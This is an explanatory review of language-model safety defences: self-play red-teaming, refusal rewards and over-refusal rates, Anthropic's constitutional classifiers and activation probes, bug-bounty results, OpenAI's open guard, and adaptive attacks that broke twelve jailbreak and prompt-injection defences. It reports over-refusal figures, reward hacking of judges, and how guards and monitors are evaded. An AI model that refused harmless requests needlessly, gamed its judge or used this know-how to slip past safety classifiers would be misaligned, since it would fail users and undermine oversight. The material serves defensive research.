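The refusal reward did not always prevent over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 without hidden reasoning, the share of harmless attack-styled prompts that it answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%. With hidden reasoning it answered 85.2%, and adding the ordinary examples raised this to 93.6%. A version of Llama with its refusal training removed answered 47.0% without hidden reasoning and 91.8% with it.

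The model without reasoning had apparently learned to refuse anything written in the style of an attack, whatever the content. It still answered 98.5% of the XSTest questions, more than before training, and only 2.4% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it. Reasoning first seems to make the model less likely to refuse because of style alone. The effect was slight for Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 94.8% of prompts without reasoning and 95.5% with it, so the evidence comes mainly from Llama.

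Results for latent adversarial training show that attack success can be misleading on its own. This method disturbs a model's internal activations during training, rather than rewording its prompts, and teaches it to behave safely anyway. After this training, 13.8% of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama succeeded, compared with 19.2% after Self-RedTeam. But the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. After Self-RedTeam, Llama answered 94.8% and Qwen2.5-7B answered 96.4%.

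The other method, Circuit Breaker, trains a model to interrupt the activations that lead to a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues describe its safety gains as limited. That fits their results for Qwen, where WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 86.4% of the time before training and 86.5% after, but not their results for Llama. On Llama, Circuit Breaker allowed fewer successful attacks than Self-RedTeam on the DAN collection (5.0% against 21.3%) and on HarmBench (10.5% against 13.8%), and the model still answered 93.6% of XSTest questions.

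Even the Qwen result may reflect the set-up more than the method. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also applied circuit breakers to Qwen2.5-7B in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, and PAIR's success rate fell from 80.4% to 13.4%. Liu and colleagues note that such methods are sensitive to technical choices, including which layers to train. The same problem may have affected latent adversarial training, so the near-total refusal it produced on Llama is not necessarily typical.

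### The judge as the hidden third party

Self-RedTeam trains a model on attacks it writes itself, but relies on an outside model, WildGuard, to judge the answers. If WildGuard labels a harmful answer harmless, training rewards the defender for giving it. The model could also learn to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer, which is known as reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that their models did not merely learn the quirks of the judge used in training. First, they trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge and evaluated it with WildGuard. It did better than the version trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. For example, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time against it and 48.9% against the WildGuard-trained version. A model that had learned only Qwen3Guard's quirks should not have done so well under another judge. Second, success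 rates also fell for the PAIR and X-Teaming attacks, which other models judged.

Their third reply is weaker. They argue that four benchmarks, including XSTest and StrongREJECT, don't depend on a judge because they come with their own labels. But those labels are for the prompts, and a classifier still has to decide whether the model's answers are refusals or harmful. The researchers also say Self-RedTeam improved on all four, but Llama's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.8%.

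An outside test partly supports the first two replies. Paulus and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues had released, with GPT-4o as the judge. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 41.1% of the time, down from 69.6% for the original model, so the improvement also appeared with a judge other than WildGuard. The success rate of attacks from the DAN collection, however, stayed at 36.3%. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 37.2%, a smaller drop than the fall from 30.5% to 18.5% that Liu and colleagues had measured. Paulus and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but they used Liu and colleagues' own model.

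In Paulus and colleagues' experiments, the design of the judge made more difference than whether the attacker kept learning. AdvGame's judge normally compares two answers and picks the better one. When it scored each answer separately instead, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time, up from 8.5%, even though the scores during training had looked better. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but say a better judge of this kind might avoid it.

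### Sharing weights or separating them

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using one model in both roles. It needs less memory than two models, and it trains the model on its own weaknesses rather than on those an outside attacker happens to find. Training took two to four hours on four graphics processors.

Paulus and colleagues object that shared weights combine two incompatible goals. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The defender's caution can also make the attacker refuse to attack, as happened in Self-RedTeam, where the Llama attacker refused 25.3% of its rewriting tasks, while no Qwen attacker refused more than about 0.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's general readiness to refuse and note that its defence improved anyway. But they also recommend further safeguards for the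 trained models, such as an external safety classifier, because somebody might misuse the attacker role.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* provides evidence in favour of sharing. Its system, Safety Self-Play, also has one model in both roles, with an outside judge that scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (complete compliance with the harmful goal). The rewards are:

attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

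defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The main innovation is a memory of failures, which stores goals for which the attacker couldn't produce a working attack and attacks the defender didn't resist. The system returns to these later in training, giving priority to items with low rewards and those it has seldom repeated. It drops an item once the model handles it well enough.

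This training cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 80.4% to 2.4%. The rate was 5.5% without the memory and 6.9% without the single shared model. The last figure is evidence against the view that sharing weights undermines the defence. The results for another model, Vicuna, should be read with some caution because the paper gives two different success rates, 5.1% and 10.1%, for the same attack on the finished system.

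Over-refusal is the larger uncertainty. Unlike Self-RedTeam, Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals, 5,000 of them, so its reward does not discourage the defender from refusing harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the trained models refused between 24.1% and 25.3%. The paper gives no rate for the untrained models, so it is unclear how many of these refusals the training caused. Wang and colleagues present the result as a success because four other defences refused more. Training also lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 79.5% to 72.6% and Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.5% to 75.3%. The paper does not compare the system with Self-RedTeam.

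Unlike Self-RedTeam, AdvGame gives the attacker and defender separate weights and does not make the game zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that in a zero-sum game the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. For harmful requests, AdvGame's judge favours answers that offer safe information on a related subject, whereas Self-RedTeam's reward favours refusal.

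Paulus and colleagues tested both systems with the same judge. The figures are percentages.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless attack-styled prompts answered | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 8.5 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 58.6 | 98.8 | 84.4 |
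| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 6.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame resisted attacks much better than Self-RedTeam but served harmless users modestly worse. On Llama, the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts styled as attacks under both methods, so separate weights evidently don't solve that problem. The Self-RedTeam figure is far below the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report, perhaps because Paulus and colleagues had to train their own Llama version from the published code.

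These results don't show that separate weights caused AdvGame's advantage. AdvGame trained for up to 48 hours on 16 processors of the same type that Self-RedTeam used. One variant had separate weights and the new game, but used a judge that scored single answers and a training method closer to Self-RedTeam's. On Qwen, it let 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks through, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for the full system, so a good part of the improvement came from the judge and the training method.

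*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, a system in which the second model helps the first instead of attacking it. WaltzRL starts with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and trains them jointly, each with its own weights, so that they adapt to each other. One model answers the user, and the other, the adviser, checks the answer for harm and needless refusal. If the adviser finds either, it writes advice and the first model revises its answer. The answering model is rewarded only when its answer is safe and not a needless refusal, and the adviser is rewarded when its advice improves the answer. The attacks come from a fixed dataset. The adviser still checks answers after training, whereas the defender in Self-RedTeam works alone.

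WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 39.0% of the time against the original Llama and 4.6% against WaltzRL, while refusals on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. A single model trained with the same reward but no adviser had an attack success rate of 13.2% and a refusal rate of 11.9%, so most of the drop in refusals came from a reward that counts them as failures. Adding the adviser reduced successful attacks more than it reduced refusals. Some training prompts came from OR-Bench, so the drop in refusals there may overstate the improvement. On harmless prompts from FORTRESS, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues did not train on, refusals fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%.

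The content of the advice mattered. An untrained Llama that was given the correct verdict on its first answer in a stock sentence, with no explanation, still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench prompts. Llama Guard 4 can only block, so it cannot turn a needless refusal into an answer. Adding it to the single trained model cut average attack success from 12.2% to 5.3% but raised average over-refusal from 8.6% to 14.9%.

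DuoGuard uses the attacker to train a guard and doesn't change the target model. According to *MrGuard* (2025), a paper on another multilingual guard, DuoGuard repeatedly updates the guard together with a generator of synthetic training data. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) reports that DuoGuard's average F1 score in English, French, Spanish and German was more than 10% higher than the much larger Llama Guard 3's. An F1 score combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. False alarms lower the score, but an operator can't use it to work out how many harmless requests the guard would block.

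## Putting a separate guard in front of the model

Self-play changes the target's weights, and in some of the experiments above it made the target worse at conversation or mathematics. A developer can avoid this risk by putting a separate guard in front of the target, because the target's weights then stay the same. The guard has only one task, so it doesn't matter if training makes it worse at others. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer can retrain only the guard, which is usually smaller than the target.

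The guard may also catch attacks that the target misses, because it learned a different task from different examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up. In preliminary experiments, the same researchers trained a target to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but the refusals did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

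The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic has built two generations of this guard and paid outsiders to attack both. The guards cover only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Written rules and a trained classifier

The first generation, from January 2025, starts with a constitution, which is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the guard should block and the kinds it should allow. In the example from Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic then turns the rules into a guard in four steps.

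1. A language model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes prompts and answers for every category in the constitution. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Further models and programs vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic fine-tunes a Claude model to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and adds ordinary harmless text collected from contractors.
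4. The researchers set the guard's threshold.

Adding training examples based on the list of allowed topics improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions needs a high threshold to let them through, which also lets through more attacks.

The system has one classifier for the prompt and one for the answer. After each fragment that the target writes, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. It first produces a raw score z, which can be any number, and a standard function σ converts this into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the software cannot resume an answer it has already stopped, the classifier gradually learns during training to use the highest probability so far:

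p(harmful after t fragments) = max[σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(z_t)]

An answer classifier of this type can stop an answer too late. In automated tests, 1.17% of jailbreak attempts obtained harmful information before the classifier stopped the answer.

The researchers set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values for the two classifiers and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the guard could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The limit for single questions was 5%. This method caps false positives, whereas SelfGrader's sum lets an operator accept more of them in return for fewer successful attacks.

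### The prototype and the usable version

Anthropic first tested a prototype in which classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a firm that runs bug-bounty programmes, it invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, and 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and a description of the guard's design, and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that worked on all ten. The researchers estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using participants' own reports, so it may be too high.

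None of the 113 reports obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine obtained such answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report obtained answers to more than five. One report seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on faulty software that released up to 128 more text fragments after the classifier flagged a problem.

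A language model graded the answers against a list of details that unguarded models usually supplied. This rewarded long answers, whether or not the extra material was dangerous. The researchers concluded that the most successful participants had succeeded mainly by exploiting the grading, so some of the partial successes were probably less serious than their scores indicate.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which ruled it out for practical use. The test showed that a guard can resist skilled attackers for thousands of hours if its developer lets it refuse more harmless requests than ordinary users would tolerate.

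Anthropic then built a more usable version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with a longer list of allowed topics and new thresholds. It tested this version on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that it had generated automatically. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant.

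Combining the best results of the two versions would be a mistake. People in the bounty programme attacked the guard that refused 44% of traffic, while the guard with the 0.38% figure faced automated attacks. The usable version's rules were also narrower, covering only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the 0.38% figure.

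The classifiers also affect people who ask about chemistry much more than the average over all traffic suggests. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase for general traffic. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so the researchers attribute the mistakes to the guard's limited understanding of chemistry and expect better models to reduce them.

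In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. It pointed out that participants could see when they were succeeding because they had an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, and that it had deliberately not repaired the guard during the test. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could keep trying for more than a week.

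### Judging the whole exchange

In further tests by Anthropic, some attacks got past both classifiers because neither received the complete exchange. The prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone but were recognizably harmful together. These attacks also tended to make the target model's answers less accurate. When the researchers applied two of them to GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The large difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggested that an attacker might find a method that reduced accuracy less.

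The successor system, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* described in January 2026, therefore uses an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then rereads it with the answer in batches as the target writes. The researchers found that their existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. But that classifier was larger than the old answer classifier, so using it for both jobs increased the guard's computation by 50%.

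Anthropic again paid people to attack the old and new designs so it could compare them, this time with eight questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it obtained answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

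### Escalating instead of refusing

Nearly all the conversations a guard reads are harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on every one is wasteful. The next version uses a cascade, in which a lighter classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, which the user never notices. The researchers could therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though it also flagged about 10% of all traffic.

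The first stage was an internal model about a third of the size and cost of the second, which was a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. If the second stage costs 1 unit for each exchange it reads, the first costs about 0.33 units per exchange, and the second adds an average of 0.10 because it reads only one exchange in ten. The first stage accounts for 77% of the 0.43-unit total, so the researchers had to make it cheaper to save much more.

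The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier, partly because of newer models and better software. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at about the same rate as before (5 in 569,000 attempts), but needed only 33 hours on average. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The failure of hundreds of paid participants to find a universal jailbreak was therefore not good evidence that none existed.

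### A probe on the target's own activations

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. The target has to compute its activations anyway in order to write an answer, and the probe reuses them. For each fragment t, it calculates

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is a long list of the target's activations at that fragment, taken from every layer of the model. Training determines a matching list of weights, W, and a constant, b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For one open model with 27 billion weights, the researchers calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per fragment. Running a separate 4-billion-weight model needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

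A simple probe trained in the usual way did not work well enough, so the researchers made two changes. First, they averaged the raw score over 16 consecutive fragments, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. Second, they changed how much each part of an exchange counts in training. The training data has only one label for each exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening, but one is labelled harmful and the other harmless, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that opening.

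To prevent this, the researchers gave each position a weight that depends on its averaged score, z̄:

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

The sum in the denominator covers all the positions in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving the innocent opening of a harmful exchange a low score, as long as the harmful part gets a high one. If the probe gives part of a harmless exchange a high score, that mistake gets a large weight and training corrects it strongly. This suits a guard that checks the answer as the target model writes it, since a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

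The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people whose attacks were not in the training data. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as few as the one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The people behind these exchanges had not been trying to defeat a probe, so the test did not measure how well it would work against attackers who adapt to it.

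### The combined system

In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to an outside classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The outside classifier doesn't overrule the probe. Instead, the system combines their raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

As an invented example, suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the outside classifier gives it −1. Taken separately, these scores mean an 88% and a 27% probability of harm. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.65, which means a 66% probability, and the system blocks the exchange if that is above the threshold.

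The probe and the Haiku classifier work better together than either does alone because they make different mistakes. When the researchers compared how classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they looked, these two agreed less than the two outside classifiers from the cascade did. Combining the two outside classifiers gave only a modest improvement over using one, whereas adding the probe to the Haiku classifier substantially reduced the number of successful attacks. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure the result, which could overstate the benefit of combining classifiers, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

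Anthropic ran the combined system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the system flagged only 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. So the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated traffic.

People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares the four designs, with the older design's computation set at 100.

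| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and outside classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

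The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest one, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If each discovery were independent of the others, chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Anthropic also changed the target model, half of the questions and the payments during the series of tests, which makes the rates harder to compare.

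The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. Both sets of figures are in circulation because the conference abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the cascade's results and the later version of the paper gives the final system's.

### Why 0.073% is not 0.38%

The first row of the table describes the "last generation", but its refusal rate is less than a fifth of the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. The two numbers come from different guards and different measurements.

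The 0.38% is an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The guard tested on that sample protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its rules covered only chemical weapons, and its thresholds allowed false-positive rates of up to 5% on some test sets. The 0.073% is for refusals on production traffic during the first week of use of a later guard, which Anthropic built on the same two-classifier plan. This guard protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and covered all four types of weapon, and its answer classifier was much smaller than its prompt classifier. The researchers set its thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

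The apparent progress depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's summary for general readers, describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct if the old rate was 0.38%. Compared with 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The second comparison seems fairer because both guards had similar rules and faced production traffic. The 0.38% figure also rests on 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which could have been due to chance.

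The cost overheads of the two systems also can't be compared directly, because they are relative to different models. The first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. Opus is larger and more expensive, so the same guard would add a smaller percentage to its cost. The table compares the guards with each other instead, and there the final system still costs about 29 times less than the older design.

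The summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every query the system flagged. Some of these may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%. The share of flagged users who were innocent depends on how rare attackers are.

### How separate the guard is

Anthropic's guard is less separate from its target than the design suggests. Language models write most of its training prompts, so its training may include few of the kinds of requests that those models would not produce. The guard and the target also come from the same model family. Both started as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the prototype, and later versions used smaller Claude models to guard larger ones. Language models also wrote the checklists for judging the attacks and did the grading.

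One experiment in the 2025 paper shows that ancestry is a matter of degree. The researchers trained the same guard from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first had been trained only to continue text, the second had also been trained to be helpful and harmless, and the third had the second's training plus further training to help with any request. The first version made the best guard. The researchers suggest that further training gives a model its own idea of harm, which can conflict with the guard's rules. For example, a safety-trained model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules cover only chemical weapons.

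A developer can therefore build a guard from a model in the target's family without giving it the target's refusal behavior. The guard and target would still share any weakness that both acquired earlier, when they learned to continue text. For example, if neither had learned much of a rare language, both might misread a harmful request in it. The experiment measured how well the guards worked overall, but not whether they failed on the same prompts as the target.

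The probe is the least separate part because its only input is the target's activations. Anthropic must also train a new probe whenever it changes the target, though this takes little compute. If an attack makes the target represent a harmful request as harmless, as Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks can, the probe may have nothing to detect. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The good result against human attackers is consistent with this, but those attackers faced the probe and the outside classifier together.

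Surprisingly, then, the probe agreed less with an outside classifier than a second outside classifier did. This is probably because the two outside classifiers differed in little except size. They learned from the same kind of examples by the same method, and both read the text. The probe learned from similar examples but uses different evidence. For a developer who wants two guards that don't fail together, giving them different information may be more useful than simply adding another model. The result is weaker evidence about whether the probe fails together with the target, because the researchers compared guards with each other.

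Anthropic designed, paid for and judged all of the tests behind this evidence. The company thanks the British and American governments' AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but the paper gives no separate results from them. The narrow subject probably helped too, because few people ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a guard can be strict about such requests without blocking many ordinary ones. Fraud and harassment are harder to separate from everyday requests about money, persuasion or quarrels, so a guard for those subjects might need to refuse many more harmless users to be equally robust.

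### Guards that anyone can download

Anthropic keeps the weights of its guards private and left some details out of the 2025 paper for security reasons. In October 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guards with 120 billion and 20 billion weights that anyone may download and modify. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer gives the guard a written policy along with the text to classify, and the guard reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy for finding posts about cheating. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the guard.

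The method comes from Safety Reasoner, a guard that OpenAI uses internally and trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses a cascade for some subjects, such as biology and self-harm. Small classifiers first find conversations on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner then reviews them. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing.

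OpenAI's open guards are weaker than its private one, Safety Reasoner. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% on an internal test of several policies at once, compared with 46.3% for the larger open guard. The differences were small on two easier public tests. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a guard that reasons from a written policy. The flexibility of a written policy can therefore mean lower accuracy, and Anthropic's approach of training the rules into the guard may suit a subject where mistakes are especially dangerous.

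A guard also has to read text written by the person it is meant to stop. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tries to make the model disobey the operator's instructions. The larger open guard resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the general model OpenAI made it from. For the smaller guard, the figures were 51.2% and 63.9%. OpenAI does not know why the guards did worse. It tested them as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the results don't directly measure how easily an attacker could mislead them while they classify text.

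Releasing a guard's weights lets attackers test attacks against their own copy as often as they like, with no company able to spot or block suspicious accounts. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) quotes David Krueger, a professor of AI safety at the research institute Mila, who warned that the release would help attackers develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Attacks developed on open models also sometimes work on private ones, so the risk may extend to people who never use the open guard.

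Others think the benefits are greater. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that openness may cause "short-term pain" but produces stronger defences in the long run, because more researchers can find and repair faults. It also gives a guard to small companies that could not train their own. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers may as well share tools that stop the less determined. He said his group had come across a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Nolan's article gives no details of the test, and Anthropic's results suggest the rate may be far lower for the few subjects with the strongest guards.

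Trager's argument is persuasive for a shop's chatbot or a discussion forum, where most misuse is casual and a single failure does limited damage. It is weaker for weapons, where determined attackers matter most and a guard that takes 30 hours of visible attempts to defeat gives its operator time to notice. An operator who uses an open guard can recover some of this advantage by fine-tuning it privately, so that an attacker's copy no longer exactly matches the operator's.

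## Why some researchers distrust every guard

Keeping a guard's weights private makes attacks harder to prepare, but security researchers are reluctant to count secrecy as protection. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how a system works. The sceptics hold language models to the same standard and call a defence robust only if it withstands the strongest attacker who knows its design and has ample computing power.

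By this standard, a developer can never fully prove that a guard works, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough, as happened with Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

Much of the distrust comes from research on image classifiers. For about a decade, researchers published defences against images subtly altered to make a classifier mislabel them, and others regularly broke those defences with variations on simple, known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of language-model defences are now worse than the image tests were. Developers often use a fixed list of old attack prompts, or run general attack software without adapting it to the defence.

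### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences, using the attacks they thought most likely to work against each. Most of the attackers were language models that proposed a prompt, received a score for the result and tried again. Some experiments used reinforcement learning to improve the attacking model. People also attacked many of the defences. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to rule out reward hacking.

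Only two of the twelve defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model reads while working for a user.

| Type of defence | Defence | Meant to stop | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 95% or more |
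| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breaker | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | 90% or more |
| Filter model | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
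| Check with a secret element | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| Check with a secret element | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

Developers originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. The results for MELON suggest that keeping a defence's design secret can add little protection. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the design, and 95% when the attacker knew everything.

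In Liu and colleagues' tests, only 10.5% of ready-made HarmBench attacks succeeded against a Llama model protected by Circuit Breaker. Nasr and colleagues used the same benchmark but let the attacking model learn from its failures, and it succeeded every time.

These researchers conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. In image research, training gave real robustness only when it kept generating new attacks as the model learned, and then only against the kinds of attack it had generated. This gives self-play limited support. Data Sentinel's developers had also trained their detector against an adapting opponent, but attackers still got past it. Self-RedTeam was not among the twelve defences tested, but X-Teaming's multi-message attacks usually succeeded against its Qwen models.

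### How the filter models failed

Of the twelve, the four filter models most resemble the separate guards that companies put in front of their chatbots. Three are small classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. One of these, PromptGuard, has a version with 86 million weights, about a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3. The fourth filter, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

The table gives results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro that did office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each scenario. The median number of tries covers only the scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

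| Guard | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

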